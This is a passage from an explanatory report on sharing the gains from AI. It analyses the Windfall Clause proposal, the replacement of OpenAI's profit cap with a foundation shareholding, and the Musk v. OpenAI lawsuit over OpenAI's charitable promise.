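Adequacy conflicts with competitiveness because larger donations reduce the firm's return on investment. Suppose a project returns 20% before tax, and the firm pays 25% in tax and cannot deduct its donations. In the 20% bracket, the project returns 11% after tax and donations, slightly more than the 10% that O'Keefe and his co-authors use as the cost of capital for internet software firms. In the 50% bracket, it returns 5%, and the firm would probably not invest. They reply that a firm large enough to reach that bracket would face little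 competition, and that by then sharing the gains would matter more than increasing them.

Profit is also an awkward measure because AI developers spend so heavily. A developer that puts all its income into research and computing power may report no profit, and would then owe nothing however valuable it became. O'Keefe and colleagues consider using the firm's market value instead, which managers could not push down without upsetting shareholders. But a firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

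### Who would owe anything today

In 2018 the only company above the 0.1% line was Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Its profit of about $111 billion was 0.129% of gross world product, so it would have owed roughly $250 million. Apple came second with $59.5 billion and would have owed nothing.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has since passed the threshold. It earned $132.2 billion after tax in 2025, according to Verdict's *Alphabet Q4 2025 results*, so its profit before tax was higher. It would owe at least $150 million, or about $480 million if its pre-tax profit was a quarter higher than its after-tax profit. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had similar profits by early 2026 and would probably owe money too. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing, as neither had even $117 billion of revenue in 2025, let alone profit.

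The clause would require Alphabet to give away well under 1% of its profit at today's levels. A typical Fortune 500 company already gives a larger share to charity, about 1% of its pre-tax earnings.

### Why small early payments matter

A firm that one day owes $488 billion may argue that it never meant to be bound. American courts can treat partial performance, or having already carried out some of an agreement, as evidence that a party intended to be bound. A firm that had paid its 1% every year for a decade would find that argument much harder to make.

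The early years would also give both sides practice. The distributor would have to set up its procedures while little money was at stake, when people are more likely to argue about what works than about who gets rich. O'Keefe and colleagues think profits are unlikely to jump from the first bracket to the third. If AI did make a firm's profits grow that fast, there would be no practice period and no record of payments.

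The promise could bind a firm even before it pays anything. The clause is an ordinary contract if the distributor promises something in return, such as publicising the firm's generosity or setting up programmes. Even without such a promise, American courts may enforce the clause as a pledge to charity. Some states, including New York and California, enforce these pledges only if somebody has acted in reliance on them, but O'Keefe and his co-authors expect that creating the distributor would meet this requirement.

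### Whether directors may sign

Directors of an ordinary American company must act in its interests, and a shareholder could object that giving away hundreds of billions of dollars violates that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where courts seldom second-guess a business decision that directors make carefully and without a conflict of interest. Delaware courts also require corporate gifts to be reasonable, and they use the limit on tax-deductible donations, which was 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the one Delaware case on this point, the parties disagreed about whether a gift to a museum was 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%, and the court let the gift stand without deciding which figure was right.

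A firm with profits of 2% of gross world product would owe slightly more than 10% of them, and a richer firm would owe a larger share. The legal argument for signing therefore relies on courts judging a decision by what directors could expect when they made it, as they should. At signing, a windfall is unlikely and distant. O'Keefe and his co-authors compare the clause to share options. In 2005 Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Earlier that year, investors had valued the whole company at only $100 million. The pay was enormous in hindsight, but granting the options was probably reasonable at the time.

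The cost estimate for the clause assumes that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounting at 10% a year reduces the cost of those payments to about $65 billion, and multiplying by the 1% chance gives an expected cost of $649 million. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The calculation discounts by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives an expected cost of about $1.1 billion, which does not change the argument.

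Shareholders would also normally have only about three years to challenge a breach of directors' duties, counted from the signature and not from the first large payment. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a Delaware court would be very reluctant to cancel the rights of a distributor that had done nothing wrong, though they admit that a contract this unusual might lead a court to depart from precedent. They are more tentative about China, where company law requires firms to "bear social responsibilities", so directors may face less of an obstacle.

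### A costly signal that costs little

The low expected cost of signing supports the argument that the clause is legal, but it undermines the claim that signing is a costly signal of good intentions. In the earlier example adapted from Spence, being thought sincere was worth $1 billion. If observers took every signatory to be sincere, an insincere firm could sign at an expected cost of $649 million and come out $351 million ahead. It would also gain the goodwill immediately and might never have to pay. International accounting rules don't require a company to disclose a possible liability if the chance of paying is remote.

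The cost depends almost entirely on what the firm expects. Under the same method, a firm that saw an even chance of the same windfall within five years would face an expected cost of about $1.4 trillion. Outsiders would learn a great deal from its signature, but its directors would have trouble defending the decision as good for shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues limit their legal argument to cases where windfall profits are not imminent. Directors of an ordinary company therefore have the least freedom to sign when signing would tell outsiders the most. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to sign.

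The proposal also argues that a signature should suggest the firm does not expect to become huge, though some people might take it as a boast that it does. Its reasoning is that directors who protect their shareholders would be less willing to sign as a windfall came closer. This fits badly with the idea of a costly signal, because a signature would then be evidence of modest prospects as much as of good intentions.

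The clause might still bind a firm whose signature revealed nothing about its motives, since an insincere signatory would owe as much as a sincere one. But it would then have to be enforceable against a firm that does not want to pay.

### Ways out

O'Keefe and colleagues consider three ways a signatory might try to escape the clause. One is to book its profits in an affiliate that never signed. The contract can prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. Ordinary accounting rules already require a parent to include majority-owned subsidiaries in its results.

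A company that has signed the clause might pay the windfall to shareholders as dividends before the distributor could collect. But a company may lawfully pay dividends only from what remains after its liabilities, and money due under the clause is a liability. This protection applies only if the clause is legally binding when the payment falls due, which is a good reason to prefer a contract to a statement of intent.

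A signatory might also sell the valuable technology to a firm that hasn't signed. Suppose the technology is worth $9 trillion and the signatory would owe two-thirds of the proceeds, a simplified rate higher than any in the brackets. If the signatory keeps the technology, its shareholders get $3 trillion. If it sells the technology for $6 trillion, the price counts as profit, so the distributor gets $4 trillion and the shareholders get $2 trillion. The shareholders gain from a sale only if the buyer pays more than $9 trillion, and then the distributor gains too.

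This last reply assumes that everybody can see what the technology is worth. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes a sale made before that value is clear to everyone. The majority shareholder of a firm that has signed the clause privately believes that one division has an 80% chance of producing a windfall. The firm sells the division to a company that hasn't signed, takes that company's shares as payment, and distributes them to its own shareholders as a dividend. Those shareholders can now collect much of the windfall, while the firm that signed may never report a large profit.

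The distributor could sue for breach of a duty to act in good faith, but it would have to prove what the division was worth on the day of the sale and that the firm had acted deliberately or negligently. To undo the sale, it would also have to prove that the buyer had acted in bad faith. Much of the evidence would be in the firm's files or in unrecorded conversations.

### What a court would order

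The same analysis covers what a distributor would get if it won a case under English law, whose rules on remedies broadly resemble those of other common-law countries. The usual remedy is damages, which are meant to put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept the contract. Courts estimate the value of a lost chance but ignore one that they consider "remote speculation". A judge might well take that view of a claim that a firm was about to earn more than 1% of gross world product.

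A court can instead order the firm to do what it promised, which lawyers call specific performance. English courts won't do this if the other party gave nothing in return, if damages would be adequate, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. A court could refuse the order on the first two grounds if the clause simply promises a gift of money, and on the third if the firm sold the technology early.

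The difficulty of proof mostly disappears once the firm has made the profits, as the law student acknowledges. But a firm that looks only at the money still has a reason not to pay, because if it loses in court, it owes roughly what it owed anyway, plus legal fees. If the debt is $488 billion and fighting it costs $5 billion, the firm does better by refusing unless it thinks its chance of losing is at least about 99%, leaving aside reputation and interest. Lawyers call it efficient breach when a party breaks a contract because doing so is cheaper than keeping it.

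The proposed repairs are only partly reassuring. The contract could let a panel of experts set the damages, but the firm would push for panellists who are sceptical about AI. It could state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic prospect, but the law student thinks an English court would probably strike that out as a penalty. Making the distributor promise something in return is easier and removes one obstacle to specific performance. The firm could also promise shares instead of cash, because English courts treat some company shares as unique and are more willing to order their delivery. This is one student's reading of English law, which the analysis says a barrister should check. It matters less if the parties choose a jurisdiction with stronger remedies.

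### A debtor too rich to sue

In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, a 2020 critique that O'Keefe later posted on the EA Forum, the AI researcher Jan Leike compares what each side could spend. The drafters must write the contract years before any windfall, perhaps with a budget of $10 million. A firm earning $11 trillion a year might rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape it, a million times as much. Leike looked for a legal fight that lopsided and did not find one. In Britain's "McLibel" case, two campaigners spent about £30,000 defending themselves against McDonald's, which reportedly spent several million, a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

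Leike's figures are deliberately rough. Under the illustrative brackets and the gross world product forecast for 2060, a firm earning $11 trillion would owe about $1.7 trillion, so it would not rationally spend more than that to escape the obligation. A reader of the critique objected that extra legal spending has diminishing returns, because a judge still decides on the evidence. A distributor with a claim to $1.7 trillion could also raise large sums to pursue it. These points answer the worry about litigation better than the worry about drafting, because a distributor cannot fix a loophole written into the contract decades earlier by spending more on litigation.

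O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a sufficiently powerful firm could escape the clause without a loophole, by bribing or threatening judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with broad jurisdiction and a good record of enforcement, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor a stake in the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in court. They concede that one contract can't settle whether the rule of law would survive such a concentration of power.

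In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning propose distributing skills, computing power and ownership of AI companies before the wealth becomes concentrated, rather than relying on payments like those under the clause. By the time anyone needs those payments, they argue, the people who control AI may be strong enough to avoid making them.

Fear of governments can also make a firm share, as long as governments are still stronger than the firm. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare because it was worried about criticism and nationalisation, though no contract required the payment. The governor refused the money to avoid drawing attention to the company's profits.

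The problems of remedies and of power are both reasons to transfer shares early. A firm cannot withhold shares that a distributor already owns the way it could withhold a payment, although the other shareholders could still try to move value out of the company. In some versions of the original proposal, the firm pays in shares, or in bonds that turn into shares when a windfall arrives. O'Keefe later favoured issuing very junior shares at signing, when they would be worth little, and holding them in trust. The proposal would make such shares non-voting, so they would spread the wealth but not control over the technology. Ordinary shares that paid dividends from the start would be easier to enforce but would cost the firm more.

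### What became of the proposal

O'Keefe credited Leike's critique with helping to inspire later work on law-following AI, the idea that developers should design AI systems to obey the law. A firm bound by the clause would find it harder to cheat a distributor if its own AI systems refused to help.

Others considered who should receive the money. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, developed a project called the Windfall Trust, and by late 2024 was turning it into a separate organisation. In *Windfall Trust*, a recorded talk, Yelizarova said the aim was to build a set of legal entities that could receive payments under a Windfall Clause. The possible forms included a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf, the perpetual endowment of Islamic law. The assets would belong to all of humanity, and the poorest people would receive an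 income first.

The Windfall Trust's newer work relies less on a contract with AI firms. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend system. The trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* is for policymakers who need a plan for large economic disruption, and the group intends to produce more tools for governments. Unlike a distributor, a government can tax a firm that never agreed to share its profits.

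No AI developer has publicly announced signing a Windfall Clause. OpenAI's former profit cap, which limited investors' returns, was the most similar commitment among the leading companies. Jason, a product manager who tried to revive the idea about five years after its publication, wrote in *The Intelligence Dividend* that it "has mostly sat on the shelf since". O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that their project was urgent, because a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall would find the promise more expensive and be less likely to make it. Their $649 million estimate assumed a 1% chance of a windfall four decades away, and a developer that now expects one sooner would give up far more by signing.

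## OpenAI: from capped profits to a foundation's shareholding

The profit cap that OpenAI adopted in 2019 was simpler than the Windfall Clause and could have been far more generous. The highest rate in the clause's illustrative brackets is 50%, whereas OpenAI's investors could collect only a fixed multiple of their money, and all further profit belonged to the company's nonprofit parent. OpenAI never earned enough to reach the cap. In October 2025 it replaced the cap by giving the nonprofit a block of shares. The nonprofit would receive less from these shares than under the cap if OpenAI's profits became enormous, but they have already made it very rich.

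### From a charter to a cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity" according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

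OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid concentrating power. It also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The Charter was a statement of intent that named no sum and no recipient.

A year later, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns to raise more money than donors were giving. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and would receive all further profits once everyone had reached their limits.

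The Economist reported in 2023 that the profit cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, it would double in about four years and reach nearly 1,500 times its starting level in forty. A company whose value grew more slowly might never reach its cap.

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In May OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control after all, a change that Jennings's office attributes to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. But OpenAI still planned to remove the cap on profits and give the nonprofit shares. Later that month, OpenAI's lawyers defended the new plan in a letter to Bonta,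 *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), and accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about the organisation's charitable focus.

### What the nonprofit received

OpenAI completed the change, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the Foundation's stake as 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them now own ordinary stock with no limit on returns. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, among other concessions, gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

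The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price. It pays off only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold when the warrant expires after 15 years. OpenAI has said that the Foundation would then receive "significant additional equity", with the amount increasing with the share price.

Suppose such a warrant covers 100 shares that start at $1, the set price is $10, and the holder takes its gain in stock. If the price is $20 at expiry, the holder gains $10 a share, or $1,000, which is worth 50 shares. At $11 the gain is $100, or about nine shares. At $9 the holder gets nothing, even if the price had reached $30 earlier. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the recapitalisation, so a tenfold share price would value it at $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. New share issues would raise that figure, making the target harder to reach.

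### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that neither party can end without the other's written consent. A court in San Francisco settles any dispute under it. Delaware Attorney General Jennings announced similar conditions when she issued her state's statement of no objection.

Most of the conditions protect the Foundation's control, which comes from special shares called Class N. While the Foundation holds them, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, issue shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The office can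 use that time to investigate at the Foundation's expense, but the memorandum gives it no veto.

On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, currently the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but may attend its board meetings.

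The restructuring gave the Charter some legal weight. Delaware's conditions include using the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, and California's require the company to publish the Charter. The company must also report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is stricter than Delaware's ordinary rule for public benefit corporations.

One condition is itself a form of benefit sharing, because it requires the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. But none of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs sets a minimum shareholding for the Foundation or an amount it must give away.

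### Which promise was worth more

Let *V* be the total value the company produces for all its owners, and let *C* be the most that capped investors could collect in total. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets nothing until *V* exceeds *C*, and then gets *V* − *C*. With the shareholding, it gets 0.26*V* from the first dollar. The two amounts are equal when *V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, or when *V* is about 1.35*C*.

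OpenAI did not publish a total for *C*. The table assumes $1 trillion to keep the numbers simple.

| Total value (*V*) | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The shareholding is clearly better for the nonprofit at OpenAI's 2025 valuation, but at $10 trillion the cap would have paid more than three times as much. As the company grows, the nonprofit's share of the total would have approached 100% under the cap, while under the shareholding it stays at 26%. Critics of the exchange therefore say that the nonprofit gave up an unlimited claim for a limited one, although strictly neither claim has a ceiling in dollars.

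If the company will end up worth either $0.5 trillion or $10 trillion, the cap has the higher expected value as long as the chance of $10 trillion is above 2%. A cap that grows is worth less. If *C* rose by 20% a year for ten years, it would reach about $6.2 trillion, and the cap would then pay $3.8 trillion if the company were worth $10 trillion.

The comparison also assumes that the company would honour either arrangement in full. A company worth $10 trillion would have had strong reasons to escape a cap that cost its investors $9 trillion, much like the giant debtor in Leike's critique of the Windfall Clause. The nonprofit would do better with the shares at that valuation if they were completely safe and its chance of collecting under the cap was below about 29%.

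The example leaves out dilution, the warrant, the details of employees' shares and timing. New investors would have added their own limits to *C* under the cap, whereas they now reduce the Foundation's percentage. The warrant restores some of the nonprofit's claim on very large outcomes, though OpenAI's public description does not give the number of shares it covers. Employees' interests also counted towards *C* if they had their own limits. Money that arrives after every investor has collected is worth less than shares today.

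Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction, and Bonta's agreement not to object depended on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Neither attorney general's document includes a value for the claim the nonprofit surrendered, so outsiders cannot use these documents to check whether the deal met that standard.

The exchange could also matter for safety. In the two-firm race described earlier, with the same bitter rivals and the same view of the donation, the risk of disaster is about 58% if both firms pledge 26% of the prize and about 12% if both pledge 90%, the share the cap would have taken at $10 trillion. But OpenAI's rivals never made a matching promise, and a rival that expected OpenAI to keep loosening its cap would have had little reason to slow down.

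### Capital, and what it did to the stake

OpenAI's first argument for the change was that it needed capital. Its chair, Bret Taylor (2025), said in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the recapitalisation would let the company raise the money its mission required and that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company. The second argument, which Taylor (2025) made in *Built to benefit everyone*, was that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the cap, it would have had to wait until AI had made the investors rich, and by then it might have been too late to pay for defences against AI's risks.

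The argument about timing is the stronger of the two. A charity that wants to fund protection against engineered diseases needs the money before the danger appears. The argument about capital is harder to test. OpenAI raised tens of billions of dollars while the cap was in force, but some investors had made part of their money conditional on a restructuring. After OpenAI removed the cap, it raised larger sums. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. The round reached $122 billion in March, valuing the company at $852 billion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*.

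Extra capital helps the nonprofit only if the company grows enough to make up for the nonprofit's smaller share. With *C* at $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion from a company worth $10 trillion under the cap. Without the cap, the company would have to be worth nearly $35 trillion for the nonprofit's 26% to match that. If the company would otherwise have stayed below *C*, any growth benefits the nonprofit.

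The funding round reduced the Foundation's percentage stake but not the value of its holding. Verdict's *OpenAI raises $110bn from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank ahead of IPO* put that value at over $180 billion. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new percentage. Dividing $180 billion by the $852 billion valuation gives about 21%. If the Foundation bought no shares in the round, diluting its original 26% by the new money gives about 22%. Press reports that still use 26% are therefore probably out of date.

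More dilution may follow. In December 2026 OpenAI was seeking another $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Denar, *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*), which would make a 21% stake worth about $260 billion. OpenAI has also proposed giving the US government 5% of the company (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*). If it issued new shares to do this, a 21% stake would fall to about 20%. Dilution would not reduce the Foundation's power to appoint directors, because that power comes from the Class N shares.

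### How much the Foundation has given away

On the day of the recapitalisation, the Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for making society better able to cope with AI's risks. It set no time frame, as Newsday noted. In March 2026, Taylor (2026) said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including early investments towards the $25 billion. The rest of the $1 billion would go to community programmes and to work on AI's effect on jobs.

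By early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news brief. Even if every approved grant counted towards the $25 billion commitment, the total would be only 4% of it. At $1 billion a year, meeting the commitment would take 25 years.

The pace is still far above the nonprofit's earlier giving, which was about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The largest awards the Foundation has announced since then include the following.

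| Date | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 208 community organisations in the United States | $40.5 million |
| August 2026 | Common Health Coalition, for access to hepatitis C treatment | $100 million |
| September 2026 | Universities and nonprofits that build health datasets | Over $125 million |
| October 2026 | 163 American nonprofits, including arts groups and local news outlets | $50 million |

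Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales* described the August grant as the Foundation's largest so far. The report also mentions $40 million for the University of North Carolina to collect data on new cancer vaccines. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, justified the September grants by arguing that no single institution has enough reason to pay for datasets that everyone can use. The awards made in December and October (the latter reported in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities*, 2026) came from a separate community fund and probably do not count towards the $25 billion.

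These sums are small next to the Foundation's assets. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI stock and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A billion dollars is 0.6% of that total. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which for the Foundation would be more than $8 billion. But OpenAI filed its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 on the form for charities that are not private foundations, and the minimum does not apply to them.

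The Foundation has practical reasons to start slowly. It only began hiring senior staff in 2026, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell. A stock market listing would make selling easier, but it now looks unlikely before 2027. Each sale would also reduce the Foundation's claim on future growth, so a board that expected OpenAI's value to multiply could always justify waiting.

### Who controls the Foundation

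Critics also doubt that the Foundation would use its powers against the company. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try once, in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left. The episode supports Weissman's view that the control is illusory better than it supports his reason, because the board did use its formal power but could not make the decision last.

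At the recapitalisation, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including Altman. Experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* warned that the company could end up directing its nominal parent. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports similar alarm among the more than 60 organisations in the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", but it creates a conflict of interest whenever the Foundation has to decide whether to sell shares, block a product or insist on free access to the company's models. The memorandum's remedy is annual training in the directors' separate duties to each board.

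The attorneys general also required that, by 28 October 2026, a second Foundation director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. In September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was joining its board. A new director who stays off the company's board would count towards Delaware's condition, but California's wording requires a director who was already serving when OpenAI signed the memorandum.

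### The six questions, before and after

| Question | Profit cap (2019–2025) | Shareholding (since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes what to whom, and in which document? | The for-profit owed the nonprofit all profit above investors' limits, under a private agreement | The Foundation already owns the shares. The company's certificate and the California memorandum protect its control |
| What triggers the duty, and how much is due? | Profit above the limits, whose total OpenAI did not publish | Nothing needs to trigger the 26%. The warrant requires a share price more than ten times higher in 2040 |
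| Who can enforce it? | The nonprofit, and the attorneys general who oversee its assets | The Foundation as a shareholder, and the same attorneys general, with a signed agreement in California |
| Who can change it? | The nonprofit's board and the investors, who reportedly loosened it before they removed it | The Foundation's board, with 21 days' notice to California for major changes. New shares can dilute the stake |
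| Who controls the money? | The nonprofit's board, which also controlled the company | The Foundation's board, which at the start shared seven of its eight members with the company's |
| What has been delivered? | No profits | Stock worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, about $41 million of grants that year and several hundred million dollars in 2026 |

The $25 billion commitment is much weaker than the shareholding that would pay for it. The Foundation must use its assets for its charitable purpose, but that duty does not set an amount or a date, and no hospital or laboratory could sue for a share of the $25 billion. For now the commitment is a statement of intent, though the Foundation can afford to carry it out.

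## Musk v. OpenAI: who can enforce a promise to benefit humanity

Musk v. OpenAI shows how hard it is for a private person to enforce an AI developer's promise to benefit humanity. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the organisation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and Musk lost because he had sued too late. No court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promise or whether that promise was legally binding.

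### What Musk claimed

Musk filed the federal lawsuit on 5 August 2024, after withdrawing an earlier state lawsuit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers picked a few of his dozens of claims for an early trial because of their importance to the public, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. She dismissed his fraud claims three days before jury selection, at his suggestion. That left two claims against OpenAI and its leaders, and one against Microsoft for allegedly helping them.

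Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. He had to prove that OpenAI took his money under a legal duty to use it for a particular purpose, and then violated that duty. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning the defendants had gained something they could not fairly keep. Brockman's stake in the company, for example, was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial.

Musk wanted the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, as Newsmax's *Musk Fraud Claims Against OpenAI Out, Trial Still on* (2026) reported. Press reports of the amount range from $130 billion to $150 billion. One of his experts traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times what he had given. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company, according to Tom's Hardware.

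### Whether there was a promise to enforce

Most gifts to charity do not create a trust of the kind Musk described. According to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, the judge told the jury that a gift can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Her example was money given to a hospital for research on a particular disease. Musk said he had given money for the safe development of open-source AI to benefit humanity, not to enrich anyone. OpenAI said he had given it general support.

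At a hearing in early 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had put in tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer replied that Musk's relationship with Altman had been "built on trust", Fortune (2025) reported. The judge then refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She called the existence of a trust a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, because the emails between the founders were suggestive but not conclusive. If there was a trust, she added, the balance of fairness would favour Musk.

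Musk's lawyers emphasized a journal that Brockman kept in OpenAI's early days. In one entry he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out, and elsewhere he considered how he might make a billion dollars. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused and tried to make it part of Tesla. OpenAI had also published emails in which Musk went along with a move to a for-profit structure.

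Brockman's journal suggests that he had doubts about how he was treating Musk, but he could not make Musk's gift conditional by writing a private note. Musk was himself interested in a for-profit that he would control, which makes it harder to believe that he gave on the condition that OpenAI would never have a for-profit.

Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company. Coates said it had created about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. That is a good answer to the charge that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, but it doesn't settle whether they had broken the terms of a gift. A hospital that accepts money for cancer research, for example, may not spend it on a car park, even if the car park makes money.

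### Why the jury never reached that question

Anyone who sues must do so within a fixed period, which in this case started when Musk knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. Counting that period back from the day he sued each defendant gives the cut-off dates.

| Claim | Date of suit | Time limit | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust (OpenAI, Altman, Brockman) | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
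| Unjust enrichment (the same defendants) | 5 August 2024 | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding the breach (Microsoft) | 14 November 2024 | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

Any claim that Musk could have brought before its cut-off date was now too late. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that he stopped donating directly in 2017 and that OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Microsoft's lawyer repeatedly cited a September 2020 tweet in which Musk wrote that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. Musk replied that OpenAI's 2019 and 2021 deals with Microsoft had not troubled him, and that only a third deal, in 2023, showed him there had been a breach. That deal gave Microsoft valuable rights to OpenAI's technology and a larger share of its profits.

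On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both claims against OpenAI had been filed too late. They answered the first question on the verdict form in OpenAI's favour, so they did not consider whether a trust existed or had been breached. The claim against Microsoft failed too. The jury was advisory, so the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, could have disagreed with it, but she accepted the verdict immediately. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it, Michigan Public (2026) reported, and she confirmed her decision in a written order two days later.

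Both sides have since claimed more than the verdict supports. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), but the jury decided only whether Musk had sued in time. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", but no court has found that they did.

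Time limits are a particular problem for promises about AI's benefits because a company can loosen such a promise in stages. A donor who sues over the first small change has little harm to show and may look petty, but waiting for a serious change may mean missing the deadline. If the breach was the creation of the for-profit in 2019, and Musk knew about it then, his three years to sue would have run out in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and most people realised how much money was at stake.

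### Where the appeal stands

Musk immediately said he would appeal, but American federal courts normally allow an appeal only when a whole case is over, and the rest of his lawsuit was still going on. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which the rules allow if there is no good reason to wait. She had not granted one, and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, when Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, described the case as it stood after 10 August 2026. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported only that Musk had said he would appeal.

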